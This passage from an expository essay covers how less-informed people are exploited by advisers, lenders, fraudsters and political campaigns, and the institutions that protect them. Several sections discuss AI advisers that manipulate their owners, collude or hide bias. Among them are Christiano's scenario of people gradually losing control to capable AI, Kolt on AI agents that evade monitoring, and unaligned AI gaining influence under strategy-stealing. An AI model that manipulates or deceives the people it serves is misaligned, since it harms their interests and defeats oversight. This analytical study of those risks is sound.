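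For example, suppose two fund companies hold audited figures on both funds. Company A charges high fees, and company B has had poor returns. Each company will leave out its own weakness but disclose its rival's, so a saver who takes every document at face value learns about both. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this result requires that at least one informed party wants the truth known, whatever the truth is. The market with hidden fees did not meet this condition, because no seller gained by explaining the fee.

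The result fails if evidence can be faked. A credulous client cannot tell an audited statement from a fake balance like the one that appeared in Holder's crypto wallet, so someone else has to check the documents, which again requires an institution.

Consulting two advisers also fails to protect the saver if they share a bias. If both earn money only when she buys a fund, neither will tell her to pay off her credit card first. Two AI advisers built on the same model could also share a blind spot without colluding.

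Advisers may also collude. Akoz and Samsonov (2023) model informed parties who first negotiate over what the listener will learn. They compete only if they fail to agree, and only in some versions of the model. In the fund example, A and B might both prefer a deal in which neither mentions the other's weakness. When interests are less neatly opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that some clients need both competing advisers and sophisticated scepticism. Less capable people lack this kind of scepticism, which includes treating missing figures as bad news.

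### Rival AI systems that are all biased

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this reasoning to conversations with several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's aims. Their main condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' aims comes close to the user's own. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system aims for good treatment but is also biased towards its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' aims is the doctor's aim.

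The cancelling is easy to see with the saver. Let one AI adviser want her 0.1 too high and another want her 0.1 too low, and write *e* for her error. The average of their losses is

½(*e* − 0.1)² + ½(*e* + 0.1)² = *e*² + 0.01

which is her own loss plus a constant. Now suppose she tests both and hires the one that serves her better. If the second would lead her 0.1 too low, the first can win her by leading her 0.09 too high, which suits it far better than losing her. The second does better still by offering 0.08 too low, and so on until both are honest. But if the biases are 0.1 and 0.3 in the same direction, the process stops at 0.1. The more biased adviser would rather have her follow its rival than win her with advice that is even further from what it wants.

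Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable mixes are easy to find. They gave a language model 100 variations of a prompt and had it rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each one. Measured against the same model's ratings under the original prompt, the best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single version. For films, where the target was real human ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A plain average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version, so averaging the answers of several chatbots is no substitute for a well-weighted mix. The results support the idea that imperfect copies of one aim err in different directions, but they do not show that companies with a common interest in selling do so.

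Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also assumes the user uses the systems optimally and draws correct conclusions from what they tell her. One of their results allows her to choose imperfectly, as long as she picks better options more often, but she must still interpret the conversation correctly. In the hiring version, she must be able to judge which system serves her best. She could plausibly do this for weather forecasts, because she soon finds out whether they were right, but not for pensions. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, relies on a similar hope that rivals will expose each other, and researchers have tested it with judges who know less than the debaters.

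### Whether smarter agents are worse

The saver's adviser already knew the truth perfectly, so her losses came entirely from his bias. This matters for a dispute about what happens as advisers and agents become more capable.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), worries that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. He expects investors, for instance, to end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. In his scenario, people gradually lose control over what happens.

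The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replies that this is a claim about agents, meaning those paid to act on someone else's behalf, and that economists have studied agents extensively. An agent can earn an "agency rent", something beyond normal pay, because the employer cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Economists have found many things that make this problem worse, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate. But Hanson says they have not found that smarter agents are more of a problem, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are typically modest. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage the fortune, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer candidates.

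The saver example shows when he is right. Suppose the adviser is not fully informed, and his best estimate has a mean squared error of 0.05. His bias of 0.1 adds its square, 0.01, so a client who believes him has a total error of 0.06. An adviser who knows everything and has the same bias would reduce her error to 0.01. But if the better adviser is also clever enough to hide a bias of 0.3, her error rises to 0.09, and she would do better alone. "All else equal" holds the bias constant, whereas Christiano worries that greater skill lets an agent get away with more.

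Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI risk, answered Hanson with examples of child monarchs. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that agency losses look modest in economics because economists study places where courts and rivals punish betrayal. The examples show that an agent can take everything when nobody stops it, but not that the gap in ability was the cause, since advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. Showing that would require comparing how often child and adult rulers lost the throne.

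Armstrong's point about enforcement is the stronger part of his reply, and *Governing AI Agents*, by the law professor Noam Kolt (2026), gives a reason to take it seriously for AI. Kolt finds the economics and law of agency useful for identifying problems such as disloyalty and hidden information. Hanson's rich child is safe if an auditor can read the manager's books, but Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

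To see whether the agency literature addresses the question, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched it extensively and consulted contract theorists. They found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. Nearly all the models also assume that the employer knows every action open to the agent. These models don't cover an employer who has never thought of some disastrous action, so the modest losses they predict are not evidence that such an employer is safe. Some economists have modelled unaware employers, but in those models the harm follows almost directly from the assumption that the employer is unaware.

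This seriously weakens Hanson's appeal to the literature but doesn't prove Christiano right. Carlier and Davidson note that economists more often study a weak individual facing a capable firm, as in the models of naive customers, which had mixed results. Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years and use the accumulated influence later.

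### If everyone has an equally able AI

A more hopeful argument lets people rely on AI of their own instead of keeping up with AI themselves. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers such people competing with AI systems that do not share human aims. The assumption is that whatever such a system could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could also do. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later how to use it.

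Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1% and following the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99% of the influence. By this argument, the saver does not need to understand a hostile negotiator if she has an equally good one working for her.

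Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, only a good enough approximation to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people might build capable AI without being able to make it loyal. Others concern manipulation directly:

- If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, an opponent can defeat it by changing what the owner wants. The owner could refuse to talk to anybody outside a controlled setting, but few people would accept that.
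- Some ideas may be easier to sell than others. People with simple, catchy aims could then win by persuasion, and people with subtler ones could not copy them.
- An AI can devote everything to gaining influence, while people also want to live well. If people spent only a tenth of their resources on it, the AI's share of influence could rise from 1% to nearly 10%.

Wei Dai, who raised several of these problems, also objected that people make mistakes about their own interests. He argued that an AI that defers to those mistakes will lose to one without such an owner, and that people may be unable to copy a strategy they cannot understand. Christiano replied that the owner should not give narrow orders such as "start a car company", but should ask the AI to acquire resources and leave the owner in control of them. This addresses strategies the owner cannot understand, provided the AI is loyal,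 but it helps less when the owner overrules the AI. Christiano worries about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". A loyal AI could have warned Holder about Niamh, but Holder could still have sent the money.

The assumption is also about groups with similar resources and equally able AI. It gives no reason to expect that unassisted people will keep their share, or that someone with a weak free assistant will resist a company with a much better one. But Christiano points out that a majority does not have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it.

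## Market records of who overpays and who is badly advised

Account data, collections of advertising mail and registers of disciplined advisers give some idea of how often hidden fees and biased advice cost people money, and who loses the most. Nearly all of these records come from markets with human sellers.

### Mistakes with credit

People make the fewest costly mistakes with credit in middle age. In *The Age of Reason*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2007) compared the interest and fees that people of different ages paid in ten financial markets. Middle-aged adults borrowed at lower rates and paid fewer fees than both younger and older adults, and recorded differences in credit risk did not explain the gap. Choices were best at about age 53. The 2009 version reports the same pattern among prime borrowers, who have good credit records, so customers whom lenders consider a bad risk do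 not account for it.

One of the mistakes was using balance transfer offers poorly. Suppose a new card charges 2% a year on $3,000 of debt moved from an old card, but 18% on new purchases. On cards of that period, monthly payments usually went towards the debt with the lower rate first. A customer who spends $500 a month and pays back $500 a month therefore does better to make her purchases on the old card, where she avoids interest by paying in full. If she uses the new card instead, her purchases build up interest at 18%, and after six months the mistake has cost her about $145. Shopping with the new card is a mistake for almost anyone who has the choice, whereas a high interest rate might reflect something about a borrower that researchers cannot see.

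Agarwal and colleagues compared people born in different decades, so a 75-year-old may have done worse than a 53-year-old because her generation had less schooling or started using credit cards late in life. They acknowledge that their results mix the effects of age and generation. If the gap is specific to one generation, it will disappear with that generation. Ageing probably explains part of it, though, since about half of people in their eighties have a diagnosis of substantial cognitive impairment.

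### Offers that differ by education

This doesn't show whether lenders seek out the people who make mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi thought that sellers probably did, but had little direct evidence. Ru and Schoar (2020) provide some in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, which analyses the terms and design of more than 1.3 million mailed credit card offers. According to Agarwal (2017), commenting on an earlier version, the research company Mintel recorded the offers that a representative set of American households received between 1999 and 2011, along with facts about each household. Software then extracted details from the letters, so Ru and Schoar could study the font size and photographs as well as the rates and fees.

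Ru and Schoar found that credit card offers to less-educated households relied more on charges that come later. These offers had low introductory interest rates but higher fees for paying late or going over the limit. Card companies also made the unattractive terms in these offers harder to notice, through small print, their position in the letter or complicated language.

Part of this could be innocent, because less-educated people also tend to have less money, and someone short of cash may reasonably prefer a card that is cheap at first. But that customer has no reason to want the late fee in smaller type, so the design of the letters is better evidence of exploitation than the fees. Ru and Schoar's data show only which offers people received, and anyone who threw the letter away lost nothing.

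The type of perk on a card also helps show whether naive customers are paying for it. In the 2016 version of the study, airline mileage cards went mainly to the most educated people and relied much less on late charges. Cards with low introductory rates had steeper fees, even after allowing for the type of borrower. A generous perk is therefore not a reliable warning sign in itself. Introductory rates appeal most to people who expect to pay off the debt before the low rate ends.

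Late fees on store credit cards are a more recent example of contingent fees. In *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) found in data from a major American credit bureau that store cards accounted for only 17% of balances but 45% of missed minimum payments, each of which triggers a late fee. Per dollar of balance, customers missed payments on store cards about four times as often as on other cards. This ratio exaggerates the difference in behaviour if store cards have smaller balances, because a customer can miss a payment on a $60 balance as easily as on a $6,000 one. Robinson and colleagues also find that a shortage of cash cannot fully explain the pattern, and propose that some shops use their access to customers to sell them a product that is profitable when they forget to pay. At several large retailers, direct revenue from card partnerships exceeds total operating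 income.

### Investments with an attractive headline

A customer who overlooks a late fee still knows what a late fee is, but structured products are harder to understand. They are investments whose payout follows a formula, usually tied to share prices, and European banks have sold them to ordinary households in large numbers.

Imagine one that costs €100 and returns €110 after a year, unless any of three shares falls by more than 30%. In that case the buyer gets back only what the worst share is worth, on average €60. If the chance of such a fall is 15%, the expected payout is

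(0.85 × 110) + (0.15 × 60) = €102.50

A savings account paying 3% would return more, without the risk. But the advertised return is 10%, and a buyer who thinks the chance of a fall is 5% would expect to get back €107.50. To see her error, she would have to know that at least one of three shares is much more likely to fall sharply than a single share is.

*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) measured complexity by analysing the text of 55,000 payoff formulas for products sold to households between 2002 and 2010. Products grew more complex and riskier over the period. The more complex ones had higher headline rates, and the gap between those rates and ordinary interest rates widened as interest rates fell. An earlier version (Célérier and Vallée, 2015) adds that products with complex formulas more often put buyers' whole investment at risk. Complex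 products and those with high headline rates also earned banks more and performed worse afterwards.

Poor performance alone would be weak evidence, because the period included the 2008 crash, which would have hurt any risky investment. The banks' higher profit is stronger evidence, because if buyers had understood the risk and wanted it, competition should have forced banks to give them a fair price for taking it. Célérier and Vallée argue that banks use complexity to cater to savers who want the returns they used to get and who look at the headline rate. Their evidence is about products, so it does not show whether the least educated savers bought the worst ones.

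### Where bad advisers work

These savers could have asked an adviser, whose disciplinary record is often public in the United States. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, the study's database covers 1.2 million advisers, with records from 2005 to 2015.

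About a third of advisers with a misconduct record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues also calculated that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the record is useful to anyone who looks it up. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those find another in financial services within a year, so about 72 of every 100 offenders either keep their jobs or soon return to the industry.

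The misconduct is concentrated at firms that serve ordinary households and in counties with low education, many elderly residents and high incomes. Low education normally goes with low income, so this pattern suggests that poverty is not the whole explanation, and that savers are worst off where they have a lot to invest and few ways to judge an adviser. Egan and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, in which some firms keep a clean reputation to attract sophisticated customers, while others hire offenders, pay less and serve people who do not check.

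These people could easily check the register, but PLANADVISER reports that unsophisticated investors do not know it exists. Concern for their reputation therefore restrains advisers only where clients can already look after themselves. The register probably also understates the difference between places, because a dispute starts when a client notices that something is wrong, and people who know little about finance are less likely to notice.

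### Researchers posing as clients

Audit studies avoid this problem because the clients know what good advice would be. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors to advisers in the Boston area. Each actor described an existing portfolio. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that benefits advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, which leads to more trading. Other portfolios earn an adviser little, such as a well-diversified set of cheap index funds, which follow the market.

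The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and to move into actively managed funds with higher fees. They recommended these funds even to clients who already had the cheap, diversified portfolio. Those clients had little to gain from advice and would have been better off without it. However, the actors attended first meetings in one American city, and advisers might treat long-term clients better.

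*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, reports similar audits of life insurance agents in India. The agents could sell term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, or whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings. A customer who wanted both protection and savings could do better on every count by buying the term policy and putting the difference in premiums in a bank. Agents still overwhelmingly recommended whole life policies, which paid them high commissions.

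Anagol and colleagues also varied what the customer believed about which policy was suitable. Agents tended to go along with a mistaken belief, even when correcting it would have helped the customer. In models of cheap talk, a credulous client loses because she believes her adviser. An adviser who pretends to share the customer's mistaken belief is harder to guard against, because the agreement feels like confirmation.

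### Sincere advisers and knowing borrowers

Advisers who give bad advice may believe in it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), by Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero, examines how a large sample of Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers invested much as they told their clients to. They traded frequently, chased returns, bought expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. After costs and an adjustment for risk, their own returns were about 3% a year below what they should have been, similar to those of their clients. They went on holding expensive portfolios after leaving the industry, which suggests that they hadn't held the funds only to make a convincing sales pitch.

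The advisers in Boston may therefore have believed what they said about active funds. The Indian agents are harder to excuse, because someone with a sincere opinion about insurance would not adopt whichever opinion the customer had. These two kinds of adviser call for different protections. A fiduciary duty, which requires an adviser to act loyally in the client's interest, would restrain an agent who recommends a policy for its commission. It would do little about an adviser who loyally recommends the same poor investments he has bought for himself. An AI adviser that had learned finance from people like him could also give bad advice while trying to serve the client.

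Payday loans are small, very expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, and many people borrow again as soon as they have repaid. Customers of one large payday lender predicted this fairly accurately on average, although critics often attribute repeat borrowing to a lack of foresight. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim and colleagues asked the lender's customers how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks, then checked what happened. The customers put the chance at 70% on average, and the true figure was 74%. Experts on payday lending and behavioural economics had expected them to underestimate it by far more.

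The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow. The other three quarters were right on average, which is consistent with people learning from fees they have paid before. Most of these borrowers are therefore "sophisticated" in the sense used for credit contracts, so explaining the loan to them more clearly would not change much.

The loans may still harm these borrowers. They were willing to pay a premium for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests that they wanted help resisting a temptation they foresaw. Others may borrow because nobody else will lend to them. Like Locke's ship's captain, who knew exactly what he was paying for the anchor, they can be exploited without making any mistake about the price, so a capable AI adviser would help them only if it could find them a better loan.

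### Fraud by age: how often and how much

In fraud complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), older adults reported losing money at lower rates than younger ones and were much more likely to report an attempt that had cost them nothing. These findings are from the FTC's October 2026 annual report on people aged 60 and over, as summarised in National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. According to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, people who gave their age as 60 or over filed 469,597 fraud reports for 2025. About 123,000 of these, or roughly one in four, involved a loss.

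Among people who report fraud, older people are less likely to have lost money, but their losses are typically larger. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* gives figures for Illinois from the same FTC database. Of the people who reported a fraud there in 2025, 41.5% of those aged 19 or under had lost money, compared with 16% of those aged 80 or over. Part of this difference probably comes from older people's habit of reporting failed attempts. The median loss was $129 in the younger group and $1,500 in the older group. Nationally, the median for people aged 80 or over was $2,000. Larger losses do not show that older people are easier to deceive. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that they tend to have more to lose.

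Who is most at risk also depends on the kind of fraud. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, reported from complaints made in 2024 that adults under 60 were much more likely than older adults to lose money to online shopping, job and investment scams. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, reports that in 2025 older adults were 324% more likely than younger adults to report a loss to a fake technical support call, and 48% more likely to report one to a romance scam. Warnings aimed at "the elderly" would miss a 25-year-old who recognises a fake support call but falls for a fake job.

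Total reported losses among older adults rose from about $600 million in 2020 to more than $3 billion in 2025. Most of the increase came from a small number of very large losses. Older adults filed 6,769 reports of losing $100,000 or more in 2025, up from 1,136 in 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*. These made up about 6% of reports with a loss but 70% of the money lost, or roughly $310,000 each. Holder's loss was typical of this group. The other 94% lost less than $8,000 on average, and the median for all older adults who lost money was about $900, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

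Only a fraction of fraud is reported. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, depending on its assumptions about unreported cases, so the reported $3 billion would be between about 2.5% and 23% of the total. The reports themselves are also incomplete, since only about 46% gave an age. The rise since 2020 could partly reflect a greater willingness to report fraud, though that would not easily explain why the largest losses grew fastest. The figures also cannot show how much AI contributed to the losses.

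Some victims don't report a fraud because they have not discovered it. According to the US Justice Department's parallel report, which National Law Review also covers, the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of cryptocurrency investment schemes between July 2025 and June 2026, and 77% of them had not known until then that the investment was a scam. Any count of complaints would have left them out, along with other unaware victims whom the FBI did not find.

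### How much of what people had

Most measured losses are small compared with a year's income. The balance transfer mistake cost $145, and four late fees of $30 in a year add up to $120. The median fraud loss among people aged 80 or over, $2,000, is about one month of the average Social Security retirement benefit. But how serious a loss is depends on a person's income and savings. In the Federal Reserve's annual survey of household finances, more than a third of American adults say they would not cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. They may have to borrow more to pay a few late fees in a bad month.

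The losses from bad financial advice build up over decades. After 20 years, someone whose savings fall 3% behind every year, like those of the Canadian advisers and their clients, has only 54% of what she could have had. On savings of $100,000, the first year's shortfall is $3,000, more than three times the median fraud loss among older Americans. She never gets a bill for it, and her adviser may be losing the same share of his own savings. She could still avoid most of the loss by changing adviser after a year or two.

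A six-figure fraud leaves no such chance. The average loss of $310,000 is nearly as much as the median net worth of households headed by someone aged 75 or over, which was about $335,000, including the home, in the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances. People who lost that much were probably richer than the median, so many may have kept a house or a pension. The complaint figures don't include what victims had left, so we can't tell from them how many of the 6,769 ended up depending on public assistance, as Holder did.

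## Political records of exploitation and protection

Unlike markets, politics gives less sophisticated people a vote that counts as much as anyone else's. They also face campaigns that want their money and votes and know much more than they do about how to get both.

### Donations that repeat themselves

Americans who donate to candidates online usually pay through WinRed, which serves Republicans, or ActBlue, which serves Democrats. In the summer of 2020, several Republican campaign sites showed donors a pre-ticked box that repeated the gift every month unless they unticked it. In September and October, about half of the large campaigns changed "every month" to "every week". Someone who gave $50 on 15 September and missed the weekly box would have paid a total of $400 by election day on 3 November, compared with $100 under the monthly box.

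Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023), in *Dark defaults*, compared eight campaigns that made this switch from monthly to weekly with eight that did not. In the campaigns that switched, the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% to 10.1% within about a week. They estimated that the switch brought in an extra $43.5 million, nearly 11% of what those campaigns received after the change, assuming that donations to the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate excludes any unintended donations from the earlier monthly boxes because it covers only the effect of moving from monthly to weekly.

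The weekly box led to $2.9 million in extra refunds, all for repeating donations. Donors did not give less in other ways to offset the weekly payments, as one would expect if many had not noticed them. Some donors may have been happy to give every week. The refunds came to less than 7% of the extra money, so either most donors did not mind or most never found out, and the payment records don't show which.

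Experience protected donors, much as it protects bank customers from fees they have paid before. By the fourth week, the box had no detectable effect on people who had already started a weekly series once, but it still affected those who had not. Small donors were also more affected than large ones. Posner and colleagues found no significant difference by age or education, but they had to guess both from donors' postcodes, so this is weak evidence that older people were no more at risk.

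CNN's reporters found reason to think that some were. They told Wolf, in *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*, that they had noticed people in their 80s and 90s making small donations over and over, and had started calling them. The first man they reached had given more than $400,000 to Donald Trump and other Republicans. His son said the man had dementia and had drained his retirement savings without knowing how much he was giving. For *How elderly dementia patients are unwittingly fueling political campaigns* (2024), the reporters contacted more than 300 of the biggest and most frequent small-dollar donors and their families, and collected accounts of more than 50 elderly people who had given unwittingly. The reporters looked for extreme cases, so their work does not show how common the problem is, but the accounts indicate that the box was only part of it. One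 81-year-old believed he was exchanging text messages with Trump himself, a false attachment like the one that cost Holder her savings.

Being Patient's *DONATE NOW* reports that the Harris and Trump campaigns both used pre-ticked boxes on their donation pages in 2024. It also reports that the Republican fundraising platform WinRed had drawn 803 complaints since 2022, compared with 120 for the Democratic platform ActBlue. CNN's reporters judged the Republican messages more aggressive and misleading than the Democratic ones.

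Competition is no more help here than with hidden bank fees, because a Republican who learns about the box will not give to the Democrats instead. Ardent supporters are also reluctant to complain about their own side.

The legislators who would have to change the law raise money through the same platforms. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission, whose six members were evenly divided between the parties, voted unanimously to ask Congress to require donors' active consent to recurring donations, as The Hill's *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes* reported. A Senate bill to do so died in committee. CongressDocket's *Uncheck the Box Act* (2025) lists no action on a later House bill after the day its sponsors introduced it. In June 2026 Raskin, Garcia and Morelle (2026), three senior House Democrats, accused the Texas attorney general, a Republican, of ignoring dozens of complaints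 about WinRed while he investigated ActBlue. One complaint came from an 81-year-old man who said WinRed had taken $11,000 from him without permission. The three Democrats have an obvious partisan motive, and their letter does not prove what happened to each donor. But if each party investigates only the other's platform, donors can expect little help from the officials they voted for.

### Paying for votes

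In many poorer countries, candidates hand out cash or gifts before an election. Field experiments suggest that this influences how people vote, even though the secret ballot lets them take the money and vote as they like.

Pedro Vicente, in *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014), studied a campaign against vote buying that ran in randomly chosen areas of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa. In those areas, money had less influence on how people voted, turnout fell, and the incumbent did better. Vicente concludes that vote buying there had drawn people to the polls and helped challengers. In Uganda, a similar campaign reached about half a million voters in randomly chosen villages before the 2016 election. Christopher Blattman, Horacio Larreguy and colleagues report in *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?* (2019) that politicians offered as many gifts as before, but votes moved away from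 the well-funded incumbents who did most of the buying. Protecting voters from vote buying can therefore help either incumbents or challengers, depending on which side relied on it.

*Temptation in Vote-Selling* (2018), by Allen Hicken, Stephen Leider and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Philippines on why people sell their votes. Researchers invited some voters to promise not to take money, and others to promise to vote by their conscience even if they took it. The promise to refuse reduced vote-selling by about 11 percentage points in the race with the smallest payments, and by less where candidates paid more. The promise to vote by conscience reduced it much less. People seem to overestimate how well they will resist a gift's influence once they have accepted it, the same error borrowers make when they expect to repay on time. The results depend on voters' own reports, and people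 who made a promise may be less willing to admit they broke it.

It is less clear that a vote seller is exploited than it is in Holder's case, because a poor family may need the cash and one vote rarely decides an election. The loss is larger when enough people sell their votes and the winner owes them nothing more.

### Making the ballot usable

Until the 1990s, a Brazilian voter had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many people with little schooling got this wrong, and officials discarded their votes. Electronic machines made the task much easier. The voter typed a number, saw the candidate's photograph and pressed a button to confirm.

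In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. A town of 41,000 voters is much like a town of 40,000, so a jump in valid votes at the cut-off must be due to the machines. Fujiwara (2015) used this comparison in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* and found that the machines sharply reduced the number of uncounted votes. Most of the people whose votes now counted were less educated. In an earlier draft, Fujiwara (2010) estimated that they made up 11% of the electorate, and found that voters then elected more state legislators with little education.

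After Brazil introduced electronic voting, state governments spent more of their money on health care, which matters most to people who cannot pay for a private doctor. Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017) puts the increase at a third. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such change.

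The evidence for the later steps is less direct, because states decide health spending and Brazil has only 27 of them, counting the federal district. Fujiwara therefore uses the order in which the machines arrived. States where most people live in large towns got most of their machines in 1998, and the others waited until 2002. Health spending rose first in the early states, and then the late ones caught up. An unrelated trend could have caused the early rise, but it would have had to reverse at the 2002 election to cause the catch-up too.

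*Free or fair elections?*, a later study of the same change, reports that the machines also stopped officials from inventing votes during the count, though they gave cheats more incentive to vote twice. Some of the change in policy may therefore have come from a more honest count. Either way, Brazil's government redesigned voting to require less skill without voters having to learn anything, and the capability gap between voters and politicians stayed as wide as before.

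Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from registering to vote. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests in seven of eleven southern states. NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) reports that fewer than 8% of Black people in Mississippi were registered just before the law, and that by 1967 the Black registration rate was above 50% in every southern state.

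In *Valuing the Vote*, published in final form in 2014, Cascio and Washington (2012) asked whether public money followed. They measured how much more state transfers grew after 1965 in counties with many Black residents than in counties with few, then compared that gap between states that had lost their tests and southern states that had never used them. This was meant to separate the effect from the general growth in state budgets and from other reasons poor counties might have gained. Turnout and state transfers both rose more in the heavily Black counties of the former test states, and by similar proportions. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) cites an increase in transfers per person of 0.57% for each percentage point of Black population. At that rate, a county that was 30% Black would have gained about 17% more than an all-white one.

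The money went to counties, and the figures do not show how much of it reached Black residents. The literacy tests also did not measure sophistication, since registrars could fail people who read well. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when people gain the vote than about the effects of sophistication. Together with the Brazilian result, it makes a strong case that governments respond to poorer and less educated citizens once their votes count.

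### Whose preferences count

A well-known study seems to contradict this. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes covered by opinion polls, comparing what the government did with what middle-income Americans, richer Americans and interest groups wanted. Rich people and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

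The main criticism is that the groups rarely disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed about 90% of the time. On the 185 policies where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap too small to suggest that the rich rule.

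Gilens and Page acknowledged in their paper that average citizens often get what they want because richer people happen to want it too. They stand by their finding in a later reply on Election Law Blog. That coincidence still matters for protection, because people who get their way only when a stronger party agrees have no defence when that party changes its mind. The critics' own numbers are also less reassuring for the poor, since policies that only the poor supported passed about 19% of the time.

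These studies don't measure sophistication directly, since plenty of poor people are well informed. But the three are more compatible than their headline findings suggest. The studies of Brazil and the American South show what happened when a large group gained an effective vote. Gilens and Page looked at a period when nearly every adult already had the vote, and asked who had more influence at the margin. A group can use its vote to secure clinics and a share of state money and still lose most of its disagreements with richer people.

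### Protection for people who cannot bargain

Rich countries spend a great deal on children, who cannot vote, on retired people, who no longer work, and on severely disabled people, many of whom neither vote nor work. The reasons for this spending become important if AI leaves most people with little bargaining power.

| Group | Own votes | Relatives who vote and work | Do others expect to join the group? | Does the state need their work? |
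|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | None | Nearly always | No | Later |
| Retired people | Many | Often | Nearly everyone does | No longer |
| Severely disabled people | Few | Often | Some fear it | Rarely |

Votes explain part of the pattern. In 1970 about a quarter of older Americans were poor, compared with 15% of children. By 1982 the rate had fallen to about 15% for older people and risen to 22% for children. The demographer Samuel Preston argued in *Children and the Elderly* (1984) that older people's political power was one reason. But *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), by Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, compared 142 countries and found that democracies and dictatorships with similar wealth and age structure spent similar amounts on pensions and other social programmes. Dictators do not need pensioners' votes, so votes cannot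 be the only reason governments spend money on older people.

Relatives are the people most likely to protect children. When American states gave women the vote, spending on local public health rose and child deaths fell by 8% to 15%, according to Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). The children had gained no power themselves. Relatives have also protected disabled people. In 1971 an association of parents sued Pennsylvania, which could refuse schooling to children it considered uneducable. The settlement opened the schools to these children, and in 1975 Congress extended that right nationwide by law. People with no family to speak for them are worse off, and a court-appointed guardian is an imperfect substitute.

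People's expectation that they will need the same protection themselves explains support for pensions very well, because a 40-year-old who votes for pensions is voting for her own future income. It doesn't explain why adults protect children, since no adult will be a child again. It partly explains support for protecting disabled people. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the Nazi programme that had murdered about 70,000 disabled patients in gas chambers. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe once old and frail, nor would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler halted the gassings later that month. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced his decision, and doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs.

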